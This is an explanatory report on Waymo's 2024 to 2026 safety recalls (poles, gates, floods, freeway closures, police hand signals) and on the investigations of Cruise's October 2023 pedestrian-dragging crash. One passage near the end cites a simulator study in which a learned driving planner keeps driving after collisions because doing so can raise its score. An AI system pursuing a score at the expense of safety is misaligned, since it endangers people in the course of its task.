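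Safety engineer Phil Koopman asked how a low damage score for utility poles could have passed peer review, simulation and road testing and been found only after a crash. He speculated that the software has a list of object types, each marked as acceptable to hit or not, with one wrong entry that applies to all utility poles. If he is right, someone could have caught the error by reading the list. If a neural network instead estimates the score from each object's appearance, there is no single entry to check, and testers would have to measure the scores of many poles in many settings. Waymo has not said which method it used. With either method, engineers needed to test the score separately, because the whole car passes a test whenever the map or the planned path hides the mistake.

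Koopman also argued that testing has to cover every mode of operation, including pullovers. Cruise's October 2023 crash, in which a car pulled over after hitting a pedestrian, is a much more serious example.

Koopman thought the map contained no error, because the whole surface of the alley is drivable, and he regarded the map change as a workaround. Waymo, however, described "a mapping and software issue" and wrote that its map updates would ensure that the map "meets Waymo specifications" near poles, which implies that the map had not met them there. Both can be right, since a company may require a protective edge around a pole that stands on drivable ground. The software change is the more general remedy, because it should also protect the car at poles that the mapmakers have missed.

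Waymo made both changes within 16 days of the crash. According to Wessling, staff installed the update at the depot the cars regularly return to, rather than over the air.

### Sixteen collisions with gates and chains

NHTSA had opened a broad investigation eight days before the pole crash. Its *Unexpected ADS behavior* (2024) cites 22 incidents, 17 of them crashes, in which Waymo cars hit objects such as gates, chains and parked vehicles or appeared to break traffic rules. The agency was concerned that several involved "clearly visible objects that a competent driver would be expected to avoid".

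Seven of the collisions NHTSA cited to Waymo were with gates or chains, and they occurred between December 4, 2022 and April 25, 2024. Waymo then told the agency about nine more, between February 28 and December 11, 2024. None of the 16 caused an injury. According to the recall report, Waymo had already identified such barriers as "an area for improvement", and software updates were in progress when the investigation began. Waymo therefore knew about this weakness while its fleet was still driving with it, whereas it says it discovered the low damage score through a crash.

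Waymo defined this defect by what the cars hit. It attributed the collisions to faults in either detecting a barrier or reacting to one, so the cause may have differed between collisions. Gates are also difficult for a system that relies on stored maps, because a gate that was open during mapping may be closed the next day. In a June 2024 letter, NHTSA asked Waymo how it deals with gated properties and with traffic control devices that people move after mapping. Defining the defect more broadly than in the school bus recall has the advantage that any later collision with a gate would count against the remedy, whatever its cause.

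The release of November 7, 2024 completed a series of improvements and reached the last car on December 26. Waymo wrote that it had "significantly reduced the likelihood" of these collisions, but did not claim to have ended them. NHTSA's *Software May Cause Vehicle to Hit Roadway Barrier* (2025), the letter acknowledging the recall, states only that all affected vehicles "were repaired" by that date, so someone who read just the letter could easily think that Waymo cars no longer hit gates. The last collision on Waymo's list happened on December 11, when only some cars had the new release, and Waymo did not say whether that car did.

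Waymo's Safety Board decided on the recall on May 1, 2025, four months after the last car had received the fix. In the meantime, the company had been discussing with NHTSA how to evaluate the comparative risk of autonomous vehicles. The report is dated May 12, seven working days after the decision, though the rule allows five. The delay makes the recall date misleading for studies of the fleet's safety. A comparison of gate collisions before and after May 2025 would show little difference, because the software had changed the previous winter.

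NHTSA closed its investigation in July 2025 without further action, citing the pole and gates recalls and its own analysis of the data (Shepardson, 2025, *US closes probe into Waymo self-driving collisions, unexpected behavior*). By then the agency had collected 367 reports, including 109 crashes, one of which caused an injury (CarComplaints.com, *Waymo Crash Report Investigation Closed by Safety Regulators*). The number of reports had grown from 22 partly because the June letter had asked Waymo for every similar incident it knew of, including probable traffic violations. The two recall reports describe 17 collisions, so most of the 109 crashes appear not to have led to a recall.

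### What the filings leave out

The field for the cause of the defect contains only "NR", for "not reported", in all three filings, but Waymo used the field for the defect itself to describe how the towed truck and pole collisions happened. The school bus report also gives no cause in that field, although it has the fullest explanation of the four. The filings don't explain how each weakness got into the software or which test should have found it. NHTSA's rule has no item for the root cause of a defect or for miles driven.

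The 16 gate collisions can't be converted into a precise rate without the fleet's mileage up to the last one listed. Waymo's driverless total was a little over 10 million miles in February 2024, and its ADS passed 100 million in July 2025, according to NHTSA's *PE25013 Open Resume*. The missing figure lies between those totals, so the fleet hit a gate or chain somewhere between once every 600,000 miles and once every 6 million. That range is too wide to compare with human drivers or with a later release.

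In a June 2024 letter, NHTSA had asked Waymo for the missing figures, including miles by month and by area from July 2021 to June 2024, the software version in each incident, and every relevant design change since March 2020. With those answers, the agency could estimate a collision rate for each release. The gates report that Waymo filed 11 months later contains none of the figures.

By then Waymo also had the data to show how well its fix worked. The two mileage totals imply an average of about 1.2 million miles a week, so the fleet probably drove around 20 million miles between the end of the rollout and the recall decision. If cars on the old software hit a gate or chain once every two million miles, for example, they would have had about ten collisions over that distance. The last of the nine collisions that Waymo added came before the rollout ended. This could mean that none happened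 afterwards, or that Waymo listed only collisions involving the recalled software.

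## Waymo's recalls over flooded roads, closed freeway lanes and police hand signals

Four of Waymo's 2026 recalls concern roads and conditions that its cars had seldom or never encountered in earlier years. Cars drove into floodwater, entered freeway lanes closed for construction, and failed to keep waiting for police officers directing traffic by hand. For two of the four recalls, Waymo had no new software ready when it filed, so it limited where and when the cars could drive.

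| | Flooded roads (26E-026) | Freeway work zones (26E-035) | Closed freeway lanes (26E-086) | Police hand signals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filed in 2026 | April 30 | June 17 | November 19 | November 19 |
| Vehicles | 3,791 | 3,871 | 4,488 | 4,488 |
| Generation of ADS | Fifth and sixth | Fifth | Fifth and sixth | Fifth and sixth |
| Remedy | Limits on where and when cars drive | New software, June 16 to 29 | No freeway driving | New software, finished November 6 |

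Waymo's filings list 3,791 vehicles in the flood recall and 3,871 in the June recall. The flood recall counted every car that could drive without a human on April 20. The June recall left out the newer sixth-generation vans, as InsideEVs' *Waymo Just Recalled A Bunch Of Robotaxis* noted, because only fifth-generation cars could use freeways without a driver. The fleet had also grown between the two recalls. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, took the 4,488 vehicles in each November recall to be the entire fleet.

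### Water on a 40 mph road

On April 20, 2026, an empty Waymo car in San Antonio came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. The software detected that the water might be too deep to cross, but the car only slowed down and drove on. Waymo said the defect was that, on faster roads, the car "may slow but not stop" for a flooded lane.

The perception software had therefore worked, and the fault was in how the car responded. Waymo hasn't explained why the speed of the road mattered, but braking distance is a likely factor. Braking gently, at 10 feet per second squared, a car needs about 67 feet to stop from 25 mph and about 170 feet from 40 mph. On the faster road, the software has to judge the water from two and a half times as far away, and a sudden stop is more likely to cause a rear-end collision. Engineers who want to avoid needless stops for puddles on fast roads could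 easily choose slowing down as a compromise, but that is dangerous when the road is flooded.

A warning had come on April 4, when another empty Waymo car got stuck in high water at McCullough Avenue and Contour Drive and had to be pulled out, according to Traffic Technology Today. Waymo's chronology omits this incident and starts with the April 20 event.

Waymo responded within hours on April 20 by tightening its weather rules and changing its maps to keep cars away from faster roads at times and places with a high risk of flooding. Its Safety Board decided on a recall four days later. On May 11, NHTSA told the company it still had to file an amended report describing the final remedy.

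The restrictions did not keep an empty Waymo car from getting stuck in a flooded road in Atlanta on May 20, a month after they took effect. More than two inches of rain fell on the city during the afternoon rush hour. Waymo uses National Weather Service flood alerts to help decide where to run its cars, but this car reached the water before the agency had issued any, according to Transport Topics' *Waymo Halts Robotaxi Service in 5 Cities Over Flood Risk*. The company then suspended service in Atlanta, Austin, Dallas and Houston, among other cities. San Antonio had been without service since late April (Claims Journal's *Waymo Suspends Service in Atlanta as Robotaxis Stumped by Floods* (2026)).

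Waymo had filed no new driving software for floods before the failure in Atlanta. Its interim remedy, by then a month old, changed only where and when cars could drive, and nothing in it would have made a car stop if it met deep water anyway. Some coverage still treated Atlanta as the failure of a software fix. The Next Web's *Waymo's robotaxis keep driving into floods*, for example, described a patch sent to the fleet less than two weeks earlier.

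One passenger's account suggests that the defect was also wider than the recall. The passenger, Knudsen, told the Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026) that her Waymo car got stuck in water three times in one trip. It first tried to pull over for safety and ended up in a flooded church parking lot, where she said an agent had to reverse it manually. About 15 minutes later it drove into a flooded road near Morehouse College at normal speed and stopped there for five to ten minutes before it got out on its own. It then got stuck under a bridge. A restriction on higher-speed roads would not have covered the parking lot. Unlike the car in San Antonio, Knudsen's car did not slow before entering the water near Morehouse College, so it may not have recognized the water at all.

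Waymo gave a lower count for that day, saying that one vehicle in Atlanta needed recovery and "a handful" of others were "temporarily waylaid", according to an Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026) article on the return of service a week later. That count includes only cars that were held up, so it would omit a car that drove through deep water without getting stuck.

There was still no public sign of a final remedy in November, when storms hit San Francisco. On November 18, water spouted from manholes on Oak Street, and a Waymo car stopped in front of it and blocked one of the few passable lanes (Barmann (2026), in *Waymo Blocks Traffic on Flooded Oak Street*). Stopping was a safer error than driving into the water, but it does not show that Waymo had corrected the fault, since the recall concerned faster roads and the older software may also have stopped on streets like this one. Waymo suspended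 its Bay Area service that day (CBS News, *Bay Area Waymo robotaxi service suspended amid storm, flooding* (2026)). It paused service in San Francisco again from November 23, this time in advance, because forecasters expected rain along with king tides, the highest tides of the year (Newsradio WFLA Orlando, *Waymo Pauses San Francisco Service Due To King Tides* (2026)).

Suspending service across a whole city before a storm is cruder than the restriction Waymo introduced in April, but it works better because it doesn't depend on knowing which streets will flood. However, it leaves the city without Waymo's service. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor at the University of South Carolina, told Transport Topics that a pause was the responsible choice in the short term, but that "you can't have a robotaxi service that can't function in inclement weather". Pausing for storms also doesn't cover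 floods with other causes, such as a water main that bursts on a dry day. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution asked Waymo how its cars would handle that and got no answer.

### Thirteen entries into freeway work zones

Waymo began offering freeway rides to the public in November 2025, in the San Francisco Bay Area, Phoenix and Los Angeles, according to Fox News. Five months later, on April 11, 2026, one of its cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into a construction zone, and five more did so on April 19. On May 18, seven cars in the Bay Area drove between cones into closed lanes where construction was under way.

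Waymo gave two causes. Either the software failed to recognize the construction zone, as in Phoenix, where the cars missed the signs at the ramps, or it put too much weight on avoiding other freeway hazards. For the seven Bay Area cars, Waymo joined the two causes with "and/or", so it is unclear how many recognized the closure and entered it anyway.

An invented example shows how a car could enter a closed freeway lane. A Waymo car is traveling at 55 mph in the right-hand open lane, next to a lane closed off by cones. Traffic ahead is merging, and a truck starts moving into the car's lane. The planner can brake hard with a vehicle close behind, stay beside the truck, or move right into the closed lane. Cones on a fast road can stand 100 feet apart, which leaves room for a car to pass between them. If the penalty for entering a coned-off lane is lower than the penalty for getting too close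 to the truck, the car goes through the gap. It avoids the truck but is then driving at speed toward road workers. Elliot Slade, a passenger in one of the cars on May 18, described something similar to The Washington Times (2026): "The Waymo started freaking out as we got closer to the merge".

As in the school bus recall, a sensible rule took priority over a reason to stay put. Avoiding a nearby vehicle is nearly always right, and years of city driving could have reinforced that priority without revealing the exception.

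Here too, Waymo first tried restrictions, limiting freeway driving after the Phoenix events until it had improved what it called "awareness and response to freeway closures". The restrictions suited Phoenix, where the closures were planned and a company could have mapped them beforehand, but they did not prevent the Bay Area events four weeks later. Waymo suspended freeway service on May 19 and decided on a recall on June 8. In the first version of the filing, submitted on June 17, it promised software improvements but gave few details (Waymo).

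The amended version of July 2 describes the remedy in more detail:

- The software recognizes freeway construction zones better.
- It ranks staying out of a construction zone higher against other freeway hazards.
- It slows down when it detects that it may already be inside one.
- It responds better to emergency vehicles, again when it detects that it may be in a construction zone.
- Waymo staff identify planned closures more reliably, and remote assistance can do more once a car has entered one.

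The third and fifth items are the most interesting because they are meant for cases where the first two fail. Waymo began sending out the software on June 16 and resumed freeway trips on June 25, four days before the last car received it.

Philip Koopman, the safety engineer who criticized the pole recall, argued in *A Third Strike for Waymo on Failed Quick Fixes* that Waymo had kept driving after quick fixes for floods, school buses and work zones, and that further incidents had followed each time. He thought a company with safety as its top priority would have investigated at once on April 11 instead of waiting for five more events, though he acknowledged that Waymo doesn't say whether it did. He also argued that temporary restrictions are hard to get right because "the world has a way of catching you by surprise", which fits what happened in both Atlanta and the Bay Area. He asked whether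 the trouble came from a switch to end-to-end machine learning, in which one network does most of the driving task, but the filings don't answer that question.

Waymo saw the same events as evidence that its process worked. According to eWeek's *Waymo Pulls Nearly 4,000 Robotaxis From Freeways After Recall*, the company told TechCrunch that it had voluntarily restricted freeway driving, proactively notified state and federal regulators and then decided to recall the software. The May suspension covered all freeways and came three weeks before the recall decision, so Koopman's criticism applies better to April than to May.

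### The same failure in the fall

Engineers spent a month changing the software for the June remedy, but Waymo cars still entered closed freeway lanes eight times between October 1 and November 6, and three more times on November 9. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries in these events and filed recall 26E-086 on November 19.

Waymo listed 11 entries over 40 days in the fall, which looks like little improvement on the 13 it listed over 38 days in the spring, from April 11 to May 18. The rate per freeway mile could still have fallen a good deal, because the fleet was larger and Waymo had added freeway service in Miami and Austin to its original three areas. Waymo has not published its freeway mileage for either period.

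Freeway trips resumed on June 25, but the first event in the November recall dates from October 1 or later. At the spring rate, Waymo would have had about 33 entries in those 14 weeks. If it had none, then the June software worked at first and something changed in the fall. A later release may have undone part of the remedy, which would make this a regression, or the cars may have encountered a kind of closure they had not encountered in the summer. Alternatively, Waymo's review may have begun on October 1 and left out earlier events. The number of entries per month and the software release each car was running would show which explanation is correct.

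Waymo also described the defect differently. In June, it said its cars were driving at speed in "freeway construction zones". In November, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026), it said they were entering and continuing to drive in a closed freeway lane under "unusual circumstances". The new wording is broader, because crews and police close lanes for many reasons besides construction. Engineers may have found a different cause, or Waymo's lawyers may only have wanted to avoid recalling the same defect twice. Either way, a car driving down a closed lane poses the same danger to workers there, and the June recall did not fully fix the problem.

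### California's freeway ban

On November 5, three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, on Interstate 280 in San Francisco, a Waymo car tried to pass California Highway Patrol vehicles during a traffic break. In a traffic break, officers with their lights on weave slowly across all lanes to hold back traffic, usually so that crews can clear debris or a crash ahead. The car briefly drove onto the shoulder, and an officer swerved in front of it to make it slow down. A driver's video spread widely.

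The June software was supposed to respond better to emergency vehicles, but only when the car detected that it might be in a construction zone. Police can run a traffic break on any stretch of freeway, and that part of the remedy would not have applied if the car had not detected a possible construction zone there.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) restricted Waymo's permits on November 11 and made the decision public on November 17. The restriction bars driverless Waymo cars from every freeway in the state, under both its public service and driverless testing permits (*DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA*, 2026). In an email quoted in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026), the DMV called the cars an "imminent hazard to public safety" because they kept entering active construction zones despite the company's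 corrective actions and restrictions. DMV spokesperson Jonathan Groveman said workers, vehicles and equipment were present in those zones.

Waymo replied that the Highway 101 incident had involved no injuries or collisions and called the episodes "largely isolated incidents", according to Potter in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. It said it was working with the state to resume freeway driving. It also suspended driverless freeway trips in its other markets, where the DMV has no authority, but continued freeway tests with trained specialists behind the wheel. City-street service continued.

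"Isolated" is hard to defend, because Waymo's own recall lists 11 events in under six weeks, after an earlier recall for much the same behavior. The company's statement that nobody was hurt is easier to defend, but the DMV's argument does not depend on past injuries. A road worker has little protection from a car at freeway speed, and a car that enters a closed lane has already passed the cones and signs meant to keep it out. After that, the worker's safety depends on chance or on the car detecting people and braking.

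Unlike NHTSA, the California DMV has to approve the areas where driverless cars operate. A company must tell the DMV what operating domain it designed the cars for, and it may not expand the area until the DMV has reviewed and approved the change (California Public Utilities Commission's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026)). The DMV approved Waymo's latest expansion, into more of Northern and Southern California, in November 2025. The commission, which regulates paid passenger service, allowed paid rides there in August 2026. Its staff reviewed Waymo's passenger safety plan and left the safety of the driving to the DMV. DMV rules announced in April 2026 strengthened the department's oversight and enforcement (California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026)).

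A state regulator can ban robotaxis from one type of road and leave the rest of the service running. For a fault confined to freeways, this is more precise than suspending the whole permit and faster than a federal investigation. The ban took effect six days after the cars drove into the Burlingame closure. It is also more dependable than Waymo's spring restrictions, because a car's map shows with near certainty whether a road is a freeway, but nobody can map every closure or flood in advance. The ban ends the danger on freeways but does not correct the software.

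### An officer out of sight

The second November recall concerns intersections where a person directs traffic. Cars without the September 17, 2026 software update might stop for an officer's hand signal but then fail to stay stopped. According to 界面's *Waymo在美召回4488辆自动驾驶汽车，因车辆可能无法遵守交警手势停车* (2026), a Chinese news report on the NHTSA notice, the danger is that a car could enter the intersection without permission. Claims Journal reports that the recall followed a collision in which a Waymo car had obeyed an officer before something temporarily blocked its view of the officer.

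Waymo has not published how the software lost track of the instruction, but the two descriptions are consistent with the software not retaining an instruction once the officer is out of view. For example, an officer might hold up a hand to stop a car at a green light, and a bus might then pass between them for three seconds. If the software responds only to signals it currently detects, the car would follow the green light again and drive off. A human driver would remember the officer and wait. The software needs a rule for how long an instruction lasts, which is difficult to write because an officer who is out of view may also have finished and left.

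Waymo completed the update on November 6, about seven weeks after the date of the corrected release and 13 days before it filed the recall. Unlike the freeway recalls, this one followed a collision.

Hogan, in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, connected this fault with the traffic break. In both cases a person overrides the normal traffic rules for a few minutes, and drivers have to work out what that person wants. Hogan also raised cases that the recall does not mention, such as a bystander waving a car through a red light.

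### How much the earlier miles could predict

Waymo drove 61.5 million miles in California between 2023 and the third quarter of 2025, according to the California Assembly Transportation Committee. It drove all of them before it offered freeway rides to the public. Those miles were more useful for predicting some of these faults than others.

Waymo's cars had driven for years on streets where officers direct traffic, so their driving record was relevant to police hand signals, but it contained too few examples of the conditions that led to the failure. The failure required an officer, a stopped car and an obstruction at the wrong moment, and only a small share of miles would include all three.

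In the floods, Waymo's cars were driving familiar streets in unfamiliar weather. No amount of driving on dry roads tests how a car will respond to deep water. As with pullovers in alleys, the useful figure was the number of encounters, here with deep water on fast roads.

The freeway failures were the least predictable from street driving because they arose in a new domain. A car on city streets does not encounter closed freeway ramps, and it rarely has to choose at 55 mph between a merging truck and a gap in the cones. Street driving could build confidence in some parts of the system, such as cone detection, but it could not show how the planner would weigh a cone against a truck at freeway speed.

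Waymo's two freeway recalls list 24 entries into closed lanes and work zones, none of which ended in a collision, so a study that counted only crashes would have missed the problem. Those 24 entries are also too few to show that the next one would be harmless. If each had a 12 percent chance of ending in a collision, there would still be about a 5 percent chance of no collisions in all 24. The true uncertainty is larger, because many of the cars entered in groups (five in Phoenix on one day, seven in the Bay Area on another) and ran the same software through similar scenes.

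The DMV wants Waymo to prove that its system can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards before its driverless cars return to freeways. The DMV has set no deadline, and the restriction will stay in place until Waymo has corrected the problems (KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026)). If "reliably" meant wrongly entering fewer than one closure in 1,000, Waymo would need about 3,000 independent encounters without a single entry to show this with 95 percent confidence. While driverless cars are off the freeways, those encounters would have to come from simulation and from test cars with a specialist at the wheel. A software release that changed how the planner ranks hazards could make many of them out of date.

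## The investigations of Cruise's October 2023 pedestrian crash

The California DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits after one of the company's cars ran over a pedestrian in San Francisco on the night of October 2, 2023. Another vehicle had thrown her into the car's path. The Cruise car stopped, then drove on for about 20 feet with her underneath.

The public record of this crash is more detailed than that of any Waymo recall. In January 2024, Cruise sent California's utilities regulator a report by the law firm Quinn Emanuel on how the company had dealt with officials after the crash (Cruise, 2024). In an annex, the engineering firm Exponent reconstructed the crash from the car's data, timing some events to the hundredth of a second. Cruise commissioned both documents, and the public version of the annex omits passages the company considers confidential.

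### The crash, second by second

At about 9:29 p.m., a Cruise car with nobody inside was waiting at a red light on Cyril Magnin Street, in the right of two southbound lanes. A human-driven Nissan Sentra was waiting in the left lane. When the light turned green, both cars set off across Market Street. On the far side, a woman stepped into the crosswalk from the right, against a "Do Not Walk" signal. She crossed the Cruise car's lane and stopped in the Nissan's lane, where oncoming traffic blocked her way.

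Times in the table are in seconds, measured from when the Cruise car first touched the pedestrian. The figures come from Exponent, except the two earliest speeds, which Koopman read off Exponent's graphs for *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024).

| Seconds | Cruise car's speed | Event |
|---|---|---|
| −7.9 | 5.5 mph | The woman steps into the crosswalk |
| −5.3 | 13.5 mph | She leaves the Cruise car's lane |
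| −4.7 | 15.0 mph | She stops in the Nissan's lane |
| −2.9 | 17.6 mph | The Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph without braking |
| −1.17 | 17.9 mph | She separates from the Nissan |
| −0.78 | 18.4 mph | She lands in the Cruise car's lane, 21.5 feet ahead |
| −0.25 | 19.1 mph | The software commands braking and steering |
| 0 | 18.6 mph | The front bumper hits her; the left front wheel runs over her 0.23 seconds later |
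| 1.78 | 0 | The car stops |
| 1.83 | 0 | It starts to pull over |
| 5.8 | 7.7 mph at most | Mismatched wheel speeds trigger a stop |
| 8.8 | 0 | The car comes to rest, about 20 feet farther on |

The software had been tracking the woman for more than half a minute before the Nissan hit her, and it had correctly identified her as a pedestrian. Within a second of that impact it lost track of her, and afterward it recognized her only intermittently, for the last time 0.3 seconds before the Cruise car reached her. It detected something in the road ahead and braked, but the car had slowed by only 0.5 mph when it hit her.

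The car then stood still for about a twentieth of a second. It sent a short video clip of the collision to remote assistance workers in Arizona, but moved again before they could answer. Two of the workers later spoke to a Cruise interviewer, and one recalled that the car "was already pulling over to the side". According to Fortune (2024), Quinn Emanuel could not interview either of them, and its investigation never established exactly what the remote team saw. In the Austin school bus incident of January 2026, by contrast, a Waymo car waited for a remote assistant but received a wrong answer.

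### How the software chose to pull over

Cruise had designed its cars to choose between staying put and moving out of traffic after a collision. Exponent's annex and the recall filing, Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), reveal most of the procedure:

1. The software registers a collision when its sensor readings pass a threshold.
2. It sorts whatever the car hit into one of two groups: motor vehicles and other large objects, or vulnerable road users and small objects. Anything it cannot identify goes into the vulnerable group.
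3. It estimates whether the contact was at the front, rear, left or right, by checking where the objects it was tracking were just before the impact.
4. It ranks the collision by how likely it is to have injured someone, using these answers and others that Cruise has kept confidential.
5. After a more severe collision, the car makes an emergency stop and stays there. After a less severe one, it makes an "outermost lane stop", looking for a place at the edge of the road for up to 100 feet or one full block.
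6. If the car is already in the outermost lane, it has met the requirement and does not need to move.

On October 2 the software got one of the three known answers right and two wrong.

| Question | Software's answer | Truth | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could the car have hit a person? | Yes | Yes | None of the harm came from this step |
| Where was the contact? | Side | Front | Pullover instead of emergency stop |
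| Is the car already in the outermost lane? | No | Yes | Car moves instead of staying |

Just before the impact, the car's own body hid most of the woman from the lidar, the laser sensors that supplied the tracking data. The lidar detected only her raised leg, which was bent up and out toward the next lane, so the software wrongly placed her beside the car rather than in front of it.

The car misidentified its lane because the map mislabeled the lane's edge. It was standing in the outermost lane for cars, next to a bike lane. According to Exponent, the map error contributed to the car's movement. Cruise wrote in its summary of the findings that the error was "not a leading cause", but the procedure suggests that the movement required both this error and the software's failure to register a frontal impact. If the software had registered one, the car would have made an emergency stop, and if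 the map had been correct, the car would probably have completed an outermost lane stop without moving.

The pullover rule had a reasonable purpose, since a car stopped in a traffic lane at night may cause another crash or block an ambulance. It would work well if, for example, a cyclist scraped the side of the car and fell onto the pavement next to it. But when the software located a person at the car's side, the rule did not require it to check that the person was not underneath before the car moved.

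One of the two possible mistakes was also much worse than the other. Suppose that driving off with someone under the car is 1,000 times as bad as needlessly blocking a lane for ten minutes. The car should then move only if the chance that someone is underneath is below one in 1,000. A location estimated from one visible leg was far less certain than that, yet the published procedure has no step that keeps the car in place when the estimate is doubtful. Waymo's school bus fault, two years later, also came from a rule against blocking others that overrode a good reason to stay.

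Koopman (2024), in *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap*, suggested that Cruise might have introduced the immediate pullover because of public anger over robotaxis that blocked streets, about which city emergency crews had made dozens of complaints. This is plausible, but Koopman acknowledged that the investigators gave no reason for the design beyond reaching a minimal risk condition. The software covered by the recall also dates back to October 2021, before Cruise charged for driverless rides, so the company may have had a pullover rule from the start and extended it after the complaints.

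While the car was moving, the woman's feet and lower legs stayed visible to a left-side camera, and the software briefly detected them but did not identify or track them. At 3.8 seconds the traction control reacted to a wheel that was slipping because her body was resisting the car's motion. Two seconds later, the left rear wheel had turned so differently from the others that the software judged the car to have a mechanical fault and ended the maneuver. This check kept the car from dragging her farther, though it had not identified a person.

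Exponent called this last stop "immediate", but Koopman pointed out that Cruise's own definition of the fault level the car reached calls for slowing gradually. The timing supports Koopman, because the car took another three seconds to stop from at most 7.7 mph, while even moderately hard braking from that speed takes less than a second.

### What the recall changed

Cruise filed its recall in early November 2023. The recall covered 950 units of driverless software, and the company estimated that all of them had the defect. Cruise said the defect could make a car pull over when it should stay where it is, and named one situation in which this could happen, after the car hits a person already on the ground in its path.

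The remedy was an update to the collision detection software. Cruise wrote that with the new software, the car "would have remained stationary" on October 2. The company installed the update in human-supervised test cars and promised to install it in the driverless fleet before returning that fleet to the road.

Cruise did not explain how the new software decides whether to pull over after a collision, and several changes could have kept the car still on October 2. The engineers could have improved the estimate of where the contact occurred, dropped the pullover after any contact with something that might be a person, or made the car wait for remote assistance first. An improved estimate could still fail if the person's pose or the lighting were different. Dropping the pullover would protect the person even when the estimate is wrong, but it would leave more cars stopped in traffic after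 minor bumps. A replay of the October 2 crash can't distinguish these designs because all of them would pass.

The recall was also much narrower than the investigation it closed. NHTSA had opened that investigation on October 16 to examine whether Cruise cars were careful enough around pedestrians in general. The agency had two crash reports, and two public reports of Cruise cars encroaching on people in crosswalks. The recall covered only what the car does after a collision. The filing does not mention how the software lost track of the woman or why the car sped up as it approached the crosswalk. Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2023) has "NR" in the field for the cause, as Waymo's did.

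The fix never received a real test. NHTSA closed the case in January 2025, noting in its *ODI Resume* (2025) that Cruise had gone out of business and none of its automated driving software was still on public roads.

### An old weakness rather than a bad update

A latent flaw in a behavior that Cruise had designed most likely caused the crash. Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed. The software followed its rules but had wrong information about where the woman was and which lane the car was in. Koopman called this kind of weakness a "functional insufficiency", an engineering term for a system that works as specified when the specification is not good enough for the situation. The recall covers two years of driverless software, and nobody has reported an earlier release that handled such a crash correctly.

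The public evidence does not show whether a recent software update contributed to the crash. The recall covers software from October 26, 2021 to October 26, 2023. The end date is the day Cruise paused its driverless fleet, and the start date is exactly two years earlier, so it may reflect only how far back the company looked. Even if the pullover rule was old, a newer change could have made it dangerous, such as a tracking software update that worsened the location estimate or a new map with the wrong lane edge. In that case the crash would resemble the school bus fault, in which Waymo's new prediction method exposed an old ranking. Replaying the crash on older releases would have shown whether a newer change was responsible, but Cruise did not publish any such test, and the public annex does not show the software version.

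In *Information Request ID PE23018-02* (2023), a letter sent that November, NHTSA asked Cruise for the software version in each incident, every relevant design change since the cars first drove on public roads, and whether Cruise had withdrawn the older version each time. It also asked for each car's monthly mileage. NHTSA closed the case without publishing the answers.

A weakness of this kind can remain through many releases because ordinary driving almost never exposes it. The post-collision rules run only after a collision, and few collisions trigger the rule for side impacts with people. Koopman noted that the software had apparently not been trained on images of legs sticking out from under the car.

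Replacing hand-written rules with a learned planner would not by itself solve the problem. *PlanT 2.0* (2025), a simulator study of a learned planner, described many cases in which the car kept accelerating after a crash and often hit something else. The planner's training data contained only successful drives, so it had no examples of what to do after a collision. Driving on could even raise its overall score, because the car could then finish its route. A company could create a similar incentive if it counted blocked lanes carefully but hardly counted post-crash movements.

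### Testing the missed chances

Koopman listed many points at which the car could have avoided or reduced the harm, but the annex supports some far better than others.

After the woman landed in its lane, the Cruise car could have stopped in time only if its software had reacted instantly. Exponent calculated that the software had to request braking no later than 0.78 seconds before contact, and she landed at that same moment. The software took about half a second to command braking. Faster braking would have reduced the impact speed, but Exponent did not calculate by how much.

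The software had another chance to react when the Nissan hit her, 2.9 seconds before the Cruise car did. Koopman's case is stronger here than the annex's summary suggests. Exponent concluded that the collision "may not have been avoidable" even if the software had reacted to the Nissan's impact. That is hard to reconcile with Exponent's own braking calculation, which leaves the software about 2.1 seconds after that impact to start braking, a long time for a computer. The unpublished pages may contain an assumption that explains the difference.

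The comparison with human drivers is more favorable to Cruise. Exponent estimated that drivers typically take two to three seconds to react to an unexpected hazard at night, so only the quickest would have braked in time. Many human drivers would also have had trouble seeing the impact in the next lane, but Cruise's car recorded it on camera. Its software had predicted paths for the woman and the Nissan that were consistent with a collision, but it checked those paths only against the car's own route and did not account for a collision between them. According to Koopman, Cruise staff called such a scenario an "insane hypothetical". He replied that it is quite foreseeable for a car to hit a pedestrian and throw them into another lane.

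Koopman's most useful point about the period before the impact may be that the Cruise car accelerated from 5.5 to 13.5 mph while the woman was in its lane, because the software predicted that she would be gone before it arrived. The car kept accelerating after she had stopped in the next lane, in front of a moving Nissan.

The speeds in the table allow a rough estimate of the effect of the car's acceleration. If the car had held 13.5 mph from the moment the woman left its lane, it would have been about 21 feet farther back when she landed, or roughly 43 feet from her instead of 21.5. Even with the same half-second delay, it would have needed only around 25 feet to stop. This assumes that the Nissan and the woman would have moved exactly as they did.

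Koopman considered the acceleration a possible breach of California's traffic law, which says that a driver approaching a pedestrian in a crosswalk "shall reduce the speed of the vehicle or take any other action". The Cruise car shifted to the right within its lane after the woman had cleared it, and a court might have accepted that as such an action. A car that slowed for every pedestrian who had already cleared its lane would be a nuisance in a busy city, but this woman was stuck in a live traffic lane with another car coming at her. Slowing down would have been a sensible precaution whatever the law required.

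Koopman's strongest criticism concerns the car's second movement, after the impact, and Exponent's annex supports it. Exponent wrote that an attentive human driver would have noticed an impact and would not have driven on without investigating. The software could have done the same without an unusually precise model of the world, because it had already classed whatever it hit as a possible person, and pausing for even a minute to get remote assistance would have had little downside. Koopman also argued that a safety driver could have prevented the dragging, which is very likely, and might have avoided the first impact too, which is less certain given the reaction times.

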